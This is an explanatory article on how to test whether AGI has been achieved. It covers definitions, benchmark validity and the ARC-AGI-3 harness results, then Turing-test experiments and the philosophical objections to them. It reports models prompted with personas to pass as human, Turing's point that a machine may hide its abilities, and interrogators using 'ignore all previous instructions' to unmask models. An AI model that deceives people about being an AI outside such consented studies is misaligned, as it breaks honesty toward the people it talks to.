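# Testing whether artificial general intelligence has been achieved

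## What would a test for artificial general intelligence have to show?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. A chess program or a pocket calculator, by contrast, is very good at one kind of task and useless at others. The term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks and wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine.

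At first, the range of tasks expected of artificial general intelligence included physical work, such as making coffee or fixing a car. Robots improved more slowly than software, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how most of the field then narrowed this range to what a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable tasks among those.

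In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, called the result a major milestone but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". This is puzzling because ARC Prize also states on its website that people can declare AGI once an artificial system matches humans in learning efficiency, and Astra had just done that by the test's own measure of efficiency.

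The foundation may still be right, depending on how one defines AGI and how much passing a test can prove.

### Three families of definition

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence require a machine to match people across cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This covers only mental abilities, so motor skills don't count.

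Other definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The remaining family is about learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, what a system already knows matters less than how much experience it needs to learn something new. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who designed the benchmark.

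A machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. One exactly as capable as a single well-educated adult would meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who write that theirs is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It would fail OpenAI's, because no single adult is better than both tax lawyers at tax law and anaesthetists at anaesthesia, let alone better than the people working in most of the economy. The reverse also seems possible. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current models can automate a field of work when they have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers. A company could in principle pay to meet those conditions in one occupation after another, and end up with a machine that outperforms people at most paid work but needs far more practice than a person to learn anything new.

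All of these definitions compare the machine with people, so it matters which people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, grade performance against skilled adults: "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A machine that beats 60% of skilled adults at everything is therefore only Competent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions, including a much stricter one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, a standard no human would meet.

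*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. That seems too strong as an objection to testing, because a tester can choose the group, the tools and the time limit in advance and interpret the result relative to that group. But any report of the result then has to name the group, which headlines usually omit.

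Morris and colleagues also grade generality separately from performance, and a lot of confusion comes from mixing the two. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (LLMs, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language) were barely articulate but general. Someone who cares only about generality can therefore hold that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who also requires a high level of skill can disagree about the same machines.

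### Operational tests and their errors

An operational test is a procedure with stated conditions and a pass mark that stands in for a concept nobody can observe directly. For example, a driving examiner can't directly observe whether someone is a safe driver, so they watch forty minutes of driving and count faults.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Turning a benchmark into an operational test of AGI also requires a pass mark and a reason to believe in it.

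Such a test can go wrong in two ways. One is a false pass, where a system without general intelligence passes. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a program made up only of special routines for the usual IQ-test questions (number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies). It might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. This isn't a concern when people take IQ tests, because human minds aren't just collections of IQ-test routines.

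A false fail occurs when a system with general intelligence does not pass. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) points out that an English vocabulary test is a very poor measure of the intelligence of a child who grew up speaking Spanish. Machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as a required answer format that they handle badly.

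### Necessary, sufficient, or just evidence

Suppose you want to know whether a new colleague speaks Portuguese. Knowing the word for "bread" is necessary, because any speaker knows it, but not sufficient, because a tourist with a phrasebook knows it too. An hour of unscripted conversation in Portuguese, on subjects you pick, is sufficient for most purposes. Having lived in Lisbon for ten years is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is evidence that should raise your confidence.

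ARC Prize mostly treats passing its benchmark as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. When it previewed ARC-AGI-3, it wrote of the gap between human and machine learning, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*). In spring 2026 it published results from 458 human players, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and commented, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize thus took failure as proof that AGI had not been achieved but did not take a pass a few months later as proof that it had, which is consistent if passing is only a necessary condition. The line about declaring AGI when a machine matches human learning efficiency does describe a sufficient condition, but it concerns learning in general, and ARC Prize concedes that the games have a "tightly bounded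 scope" with fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

Failing a test proves that a system is not an AGI only if every generally intelligent system would pass the test, and nobody has shown that.

Most tests provide evidence, and its strength depends on how often systems with and without general intelligence would pass. In a hypothetical test, a system with general intelligence would pass 95% of the time and a system without it 50% of the time. A pass would multiply the odds that a system has general intelligence by 95/50, slightly less than doubling them. A failure would multiply the odds by 5/50, reducing them tenfold. A failure can therefore be quite informative even when a pass on the same test is very weak evidence.

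Roitblat thinks that passing a test can't show general intelligence, because inferring the cause from the success is a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. A student who gets a perfect exam score may have known the subject or had the answer key. The logic is right, so a benchmark pass isn't sufficient by itself, but it can still be evidence. Testers can strengthen that evidence by ruling out other explanations, for example by keeping the answers from the system.

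Roitblat disagrees with Morris and colleagues, however, about whether it matters how a system gets its answers. Roitblat thinks it does, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises Morris and colleagues' principles as judging a system by what it can do, not by the process it uses. Legg and Hutter note that objections like Roitblat's apply to any test that looks only at external behaviour, which is most intelligence tests, including those people take.

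### Why a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where it applies to tests of qualities such as personality. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 32.4% compared machine scores with human performance as a baseline. This is a weakness for testing AGI, which is defined by comparison with humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the same criticism of AGI benchmarks in particular, and adds that they miss much of human cognition. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers still tend to report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself.

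A good score on a human exam is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a good score on one kind of question predicts decent performance on others. Machines' abilities are more uneven, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that a mathematics exam would not have revealed.

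Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a system's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence of it. The two older ARC benchmarks consist of coloured grids, which models receive as plain numbers. When testers checked Google's Gemini 3, their prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colour code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This doesn't show that the model had the answers, since official scores come from private puzzles. But developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. The private puzzles may then not be very new to the model.

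Benchmark scores can become misleading without anyone acting in bad faith. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Bean and colleagues describe how developers keep whatever techniques raise a benchmark score, so that over the years the whole field's methods come to fit the benchmark, even if no one trains on the test items.

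Eventually the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten models from June to November 2026 that all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so they do differ, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores don't show it.

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, but 62.7% with the foundation's plainer harness, where it had to rely on its own visible notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, since it solved no puzzles and only let the model keep its earlier work. Still, with any pass mark between those two scores, Astra would have passed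 with one harness and failed with the other.

### What a good test would look like

Legg and Hutter drew up a list of properties that they would want from a test of intelligence:

| Property | What it requires of the test |
|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence and not some related quantity |
| Informative | It gives a number, or a set of numbers |
| Wide range | It covers low levels of intelligence up to superintelligence |
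| General | It works for anything from a fly to a learning algorithm |
| Dynamic | It takes direct account of learning and adapting over time |
| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species |
| Fundamental | It needs no revision as technology and knowledge change |
| Formal | It has a precise definition, ideally a mathematical one |
| Objective | It does not depend on the opinions of human judges |
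| Fully defined | It leaves no part unspecified |
| Universal | It does not take humans as the standard |
| Practical | It runs quickly and automatically |

Some requirements for a test meant to measure intelligence of any kind don't apply to a test for AGI, because a test of whether a machine matches humans has to use humans as the standard.

Even on their own terms, no test could easily have all twelve. Formal pulls against practical, and their own proposal, universal intelligence, shows how:

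$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, the system that acts. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, and μ is one of them. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

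This definition is about as formal and general as a definition can get, but nobody can run it as a test because it covers infinitely many environments and K is incomputable, meaning that no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. A usable version would have to sample some environments and replace K with something computable. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, makes that replacement and works in practice, including on people. But it consists of fixed sequence puzzles, and Legg and Hutter criticize it for being static.

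Legg and Hutter wanted a test to be "fundamental", meaning that it would never need changing. AGI tests have had more trouble with this property than with any other. *ARC-AGI-3*, by contrast, argues that the gap between machines and people is "definitionally a moving target", so each advance calls for a new version. ARC Prize is already working out what should come after ARC-AGI-3.

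## What is the Turing test, and have machines passed it?

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in a written conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, decades before anyone used the term artificial general intelligence. Large language models have passed one common version, but one of them clearly failed a version closer to Turing's instructions.

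### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and wanted to replace it with one that an experiment could answer. He began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, so he may lie about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, since the man can copy any protest that she is the real woman.

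Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. Some readers think this means the machine must pretend to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 edition of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because Turing later has a man play against the machine. He thinks the machine only has to pass as human, and that the man-woman game is meant to show how often interrogators get it wrong when both players are people.

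The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. Turing also wanted to separate intellectual from physical abilities, and saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator can still ask about almost anything, including poetry, chess and arithmetic.

The machine is allowed to deceive. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. A machine that gave the right answer instantly would reveal that it was a machine, so a good player has to hide some of its abilities. Turing conceded that a machine might lose the game because it thinks very differently from a person, a result the previous section called a false fail.

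Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People often treat this as the pass mark. In 2014, the organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed on this basis. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misreads a prediction as a criterion. It also points out that in a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile if fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes counts as passing.

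Turing set no official pass mark. His paper compares the machine's results with those of the man-woman game, so experimenters must run that game too to find out what score a machine needs. Most skip it and use 50% instead.

### Two players or three

Turing also mentioned a simpler, two-party form of the game, which he compared to an oral exam. In it, a judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a person or a machine.

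In a two-party test, a score of 50% has no special meaning, because a judge who called everyone human would give every machine 100%. A machine's score should instead be compared with how often judges call real people human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, below the 67% for actual humans. In a second group, the newer GPT-4o scored 77%, compared with 71% for people.

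The largest experiment of this kind was an online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players paired with a bot recognised it only 60% of the time.

In the three-party form, the judge talks to a person and a machine and must decide which is which. A judge who guesses will be right half the time, regardless of how readily they believe a player is human, so 50% is a meaningful baseline. This form is also usually harder for the machine, because the judge can ask both players the same question and compare their answers.

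### How many games make a pass?

Experimenters usually say a machine has passed a three-party test if the judges' accuracy is not significantly different from 50%. Whether a machine passes by this standard depends a great deal on the number of games.

Suppose judges can identify a certain machine 60% of the time, so they are better than chance but not by much. To decide whether a result is significant, a researcher calculates how likely pure guessing would be to give a result at least that far from an even split. For k correct answers in n games, where k is more than half of n, this probability is

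$$p = 2\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

The sum is the chance of getting k or more right by guessing, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally lopsided results in the other direction. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 5%.

| Games | Correct identifications | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 50% | Pass |
| 100 | 60 | 5.7% | Pass, barely |
| 200 | 120 | 0.6% | Fail |

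The machine is equally good in all three rows. It passes the short tests because they are too small to detect its weakness. If judges give 12 correct answers out of 20, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the result is very little evidence of whether they can spot the machine.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ran into this problem with a harder variant of the test, in which a system built on a language model imitates a particular person. The system drew on ten years of a researcher's private messages, and the researcher's friends and colleagues had to tell the two apart. They correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds (65%), which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.26). Wellyanto and colleagues sensibly treat the figure as no more than suggestive and don't declare a pass.

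Researchers can guard against passes of this kind by playing many games and by checking that the same judges can identify a primitive chatbot. If the judges can't, they aren't paying attention or the test isn't sensitive enough.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best evidence that machines have passed comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first circulated as a preprint in March 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded them before seeing the results.

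Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a randomly assigned machine for up to five minutes. Messages could have up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. The interrogator then said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. This produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

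Of the four machines, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were the serious candidates. GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines.

Jones and Bergen gave the two candidates one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

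The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine often enough to show that the test could detect a bad machine. GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly passed. LLaMa's result is weaker, because among the undergraduates it won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%.

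Whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona also depends on the pass mark. Interrogators correctly picked the human over it in 64% of games. This would fulfil Turing's forecast that they would be right no more than 70% of the time, but the undergraduates, taken separately, were clearly better than chance at spotting the model.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is odd in a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. Interrogators who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so they must have been responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, and misinterpreting it. One could argue that GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from a human and failed. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people wouldn't split the votes evenly either, since some people seem more typically human than others. On their account, the test measures how well a player matches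 the interrogator's idea of a human, and a machine can do that better than most humans. A win rate significantly above 50% also has a statistical advantage over one near 50%, because it can't result merely from running too few games to find a difference.

#### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the other player's job or day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined.

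Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about these subjects. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for getting a model to drop its role. These tactics were rare, and the interrogators who used them may simply have been more skilled.

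The most common reasons for a verdict were writing style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts based on a player's ignorance were more often right, since a person is less likely than a model to know an obscure fact. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. This partly explains how a program from the 1960s could do as well as GPT-4o, which kept its usual polite manner.

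#### Does the persona make it cheating?

Jones and Bergen don't think that needing a prompt disqualifies a model from passing. Every program needs some instructions, and a model without any would fail simply because it would identify itself as an AI. A developer could also train the prompted behaviour into the model, which would then need no prompt.

This seems right as a defence of the result, but it changes who deserves the credit. GPT-4.5 was told to seem human but won only 36% of its games until researchers also told it how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The prompt matters here in the same way as the harness did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

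#### Longer games

The 2026 version adds an experiment to address the complaint that five minutes is too short. Another 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Both language models passed again, and GPT-5's win rate was borderline significantly better than chance. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games against people from the same website, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be luck. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably identify the human.

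### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues, whose experiment first appeared in 2025, argue that nobody before them had followed Turing's instructions properly. They invited people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to play one game each, in person, in separate rooms and without a time limit. Interrogators practised with a dummy chatbot, then chatted with the two players on two laptops and marked their decision with sticky notes reading "HUMAN" and "COMPUTER". The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges shouldn't be experts on machines.

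They also ran the man-woman game, which other experimenters had left out. After exclusions, there were 37 games of each kind.

In the man-woman game, the men fooled interrogators in 21 of 37 cases (57%). Under Turing's own comparison, a machine would have to match that rate. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one interrogator out of 37 (3%).

That model clearly failed the test with that prompt. Temtsin and colleagues go further, calling it "premature" to claim that language models have passed. They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but the evidence points more towards other differences between the experiments.

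Interrogators in the computer game took a median of 12 minutes, less than the 15 minutes in Jones and Bergen's longer games. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right. Interrogators were right in every game that ended within five minutes, the opposite of what one would expect if haste were the machine's main advantage.

**Instructions.** Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university, to seldom ask questions, and to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" with frequent grammatical errors. This is nearly the opposite of Jones and Bergen's slangy persona. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with the right persona, so a stiff prompt could lower a model's win rate considerably. The prompt also asked the model to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by producing text. Unless the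 chat software added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did, the speed of the replies could have revealed that they came from a machine.

**Judges.** The New Zealand interrogators had practised and sat in a quiet room. They were also from the same university as the human player, so they could ask about campus life. Jones and Bergen suspect that similar common ground helped their undergraduates, who did better than the Prolific group. Still, those undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

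GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and models of its generation may have been too weak for the three-party test. Temtsin and colleagues cite another three-party test in which the interrogator spotted ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games.

The model and its instructions probably account for most of the gap, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. To find out, someone would have to run a newer model with a good persona under Temtsin and colleagues' conditions. If the man-woman benchmark of 57% applied to Jones and Bergen's participants, GPT-4.5 would pass easily and GPT-5 narrowly, while LLaMa would fall just short. The benchmark may not apply, though, since 37 games at a single university give only a rough estimate.

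### Tests of newer models

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 comes closer to filling this gap. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in three-party games that had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

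In the 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This meets the preregistered criterion for a pass. The sample is small (even 23 correct answers would not have been significantly better than chance), but the split between right and wrong answers was about as even as possible.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona prompt. It came up with a casual young adult who uses incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists and balanced arguments, similar to the character that Jones and Bergen had designed. So Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human may already be out of date. The researchers did add one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human's, which removed length as a possible clue.

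The judges' main mistake was to trust slang. In 23 rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only two.

Passing the test in text doesn't mean passing it in speech. In the spoken conversations tested in *Human or Machine? (2026)*, listeners judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They judged each machine to be human less than 40% of the time in both languages. Most of the systems came from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but Turing's text-only rule clearly made the test easier for machines.

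Even in text, machines that fool people don't necessarily write like people. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a model. People found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, though they still did better than chance. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was a much better judge than the people. The judges couldn't ask questions, so this wasn't a full Turing test. But it shows that when human judges score near 50%, a better judge may still be able to find differences in the text.

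## What does passing a conversation test leave open?

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt, but Jones and Bergen don't claim that this makes it generally intelligent. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they call it a test of "humanlikeness". They suggest that Turing may have seen a lack of intelligence as the biggest obstacle to seeming human. If so, a machine that seemed human would very probably be intelligent.

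Philosophers have spent decades looking for cases in which an unintelligent machine would pass a conversation test or an intelligent one would fail it. A machine might also converse as well as people do but be unable to do much else.

### A machine that has memorised every conversation

The best-known example of a machine passing a conversation test without intelligence is a thought experiment. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. Programmers write them all in advance. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it keeps only the conversations that start with the three lines so far, picks one and types the fourth.

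Block imagines a machine that would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but only by searching a list. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block also gives a rough count of the conversations. He starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour of conversation takes about 100 sentences, so the number of possible sequences is

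$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. Only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, which leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. McDermott (2013) counts more carefully in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over 50 turns, the number of possible input sequences has more than 18,000 digits.

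No such table could exist. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, works out how soon a machine of this kind would run out of answers. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with every added character, and a table that covers all texts of n characters needs about 2ⁿ entries. If the universe can store at most N bits, the longest conversation that a table could cover is

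$$n = \log_2 N$$

Shieber's deliberately generous estimate of N is 10²⁰⁰, which gives a limit of about 670 characters, or 140 words. People can say that much in under a minute. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would only rise to about 800 words. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time signals need to travel through such an enormous memory. This cuts the limit to a few seconds, according to Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

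The same formula shows that the language models in Jones and Bergen's games weren't tables of this kind. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size could cover only about the first 43 characters of a conversation, but the model kept conversations going for several minutes.

Block thinks it doesn't matter that the table is physically impossible. He wants to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough for that. McDermott isn't sure the table is a counterexample. Someone might produce it by automatically converting a working computer model of a mind, and it would then be unclear why the model should count as intelligent but the table shouldn't. But even if Block is right about the definition, a tester only has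 to worry about machines that someone could build.

Some machines may pass a conversation test without being intelligent. Block suggests combining a small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. ELIZA looked for keywords, so a remark about someone's father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It won 23% of its games against real people. Such a machine is a more realistic danger than a giant table of stored conversations, and whether it passes depends on how hard the judge tries to expose it.

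### What an unrestricted questioner can find out

Daniel Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (first published in 1985) defends the Turing test on the grounds that an interrogator who can ask about anything can probe almost any ability. Shieber quotes Dennett as calling the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". An interrogator could ask a player to explain a joke, change one word so that it stops being funny, and say which of two relatives would find it offensive. A program that relied on a set of tricks seems unlikely to handle every request of this sort.

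Some critics object that conversation is only one skill among many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that conversation draws on many others, such as memory, simple arithmetic and an understanding of the rules of games, and that an interrogator can test each of them.

Shieber adds a statistical argument for why a limited number of questions can be enough. Suppose an interrogator picks k lines of questioning at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly to more than 75% of them. The probability that a machine would do this well if it could handle less than half of all possible lines of questioning is below

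$$e^{-k/16}$$

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So you can learn a lot from a sample about questions that nobody asked, as long as the sample is random.

Five minutes of casual chat is nothing like a random sample of a model's abilities. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk and seldom asked about knowledge or reasoning. The prompt also told the models to be a 19-year-old who usually answers in fewer than five words and does not have "expansive world knowledge", which made their abilities even harder to judge. An interrogator who asked this character about chess and got a vague answer couldn't conclude anything, since plenty of 19-year-olds know little about chess. Eugene Goostman's developers had used the same trick when they made their chatbot a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language.

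Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. That is a good reason to think GPT-4.5 was very good at what the interrogators tested. But if the person and the machine are both making small talk, the test compares them only on that skill.

Dennett's defence therefore applies to a much more demanding test than the one GPT-4.5 passed. More time helps only if interrogators use it well, and many interrogators in the long Finnish games relied on slang. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology as interrogators and offering incentives. Current models might well pass that test too, since they know a lot about most subjects, and they might be more likely to fail by knowing too much than too little.

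### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment is often cited as an objection to the Turing test. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to work out which symbols to send back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer, too, only manipulates symbols by rules, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

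A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese, especially if it controlled a robot with cameras and other sensors. Philosophers still disagree about this.

Shieber illustrates the wider dispute with two comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so someone can fake the symptoms without having it. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If someone has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say they were only pretending to be fluent.

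The usual definitions of artificial general intelligence are closer to fluency than to understanding, because they describe what a machine can do or learn to do. Searle assumes that the room can answer as well as a Chinese speaker, so his argument can't show that a machine lacks any of those abilities. His argument matters to people who think AGI also requires understanding, but no test of behaviour could satisfy them.

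### Failing for not being human enough

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that interrogators could always catch a machine by asking about things people learn only by living a human life. In one of French's "rating games", players judge made-up names. French expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" a good one for a teddy bear. In another, players rate pens as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French also proposed measuring reaction times, because people recognise a word such as "butter" faster after a related word such as "bread".

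A machine could be highly intelligent and still get these wrong. French concluded that the test detects only "culturally-oriented intelligence" and that no machine would ever pass it.

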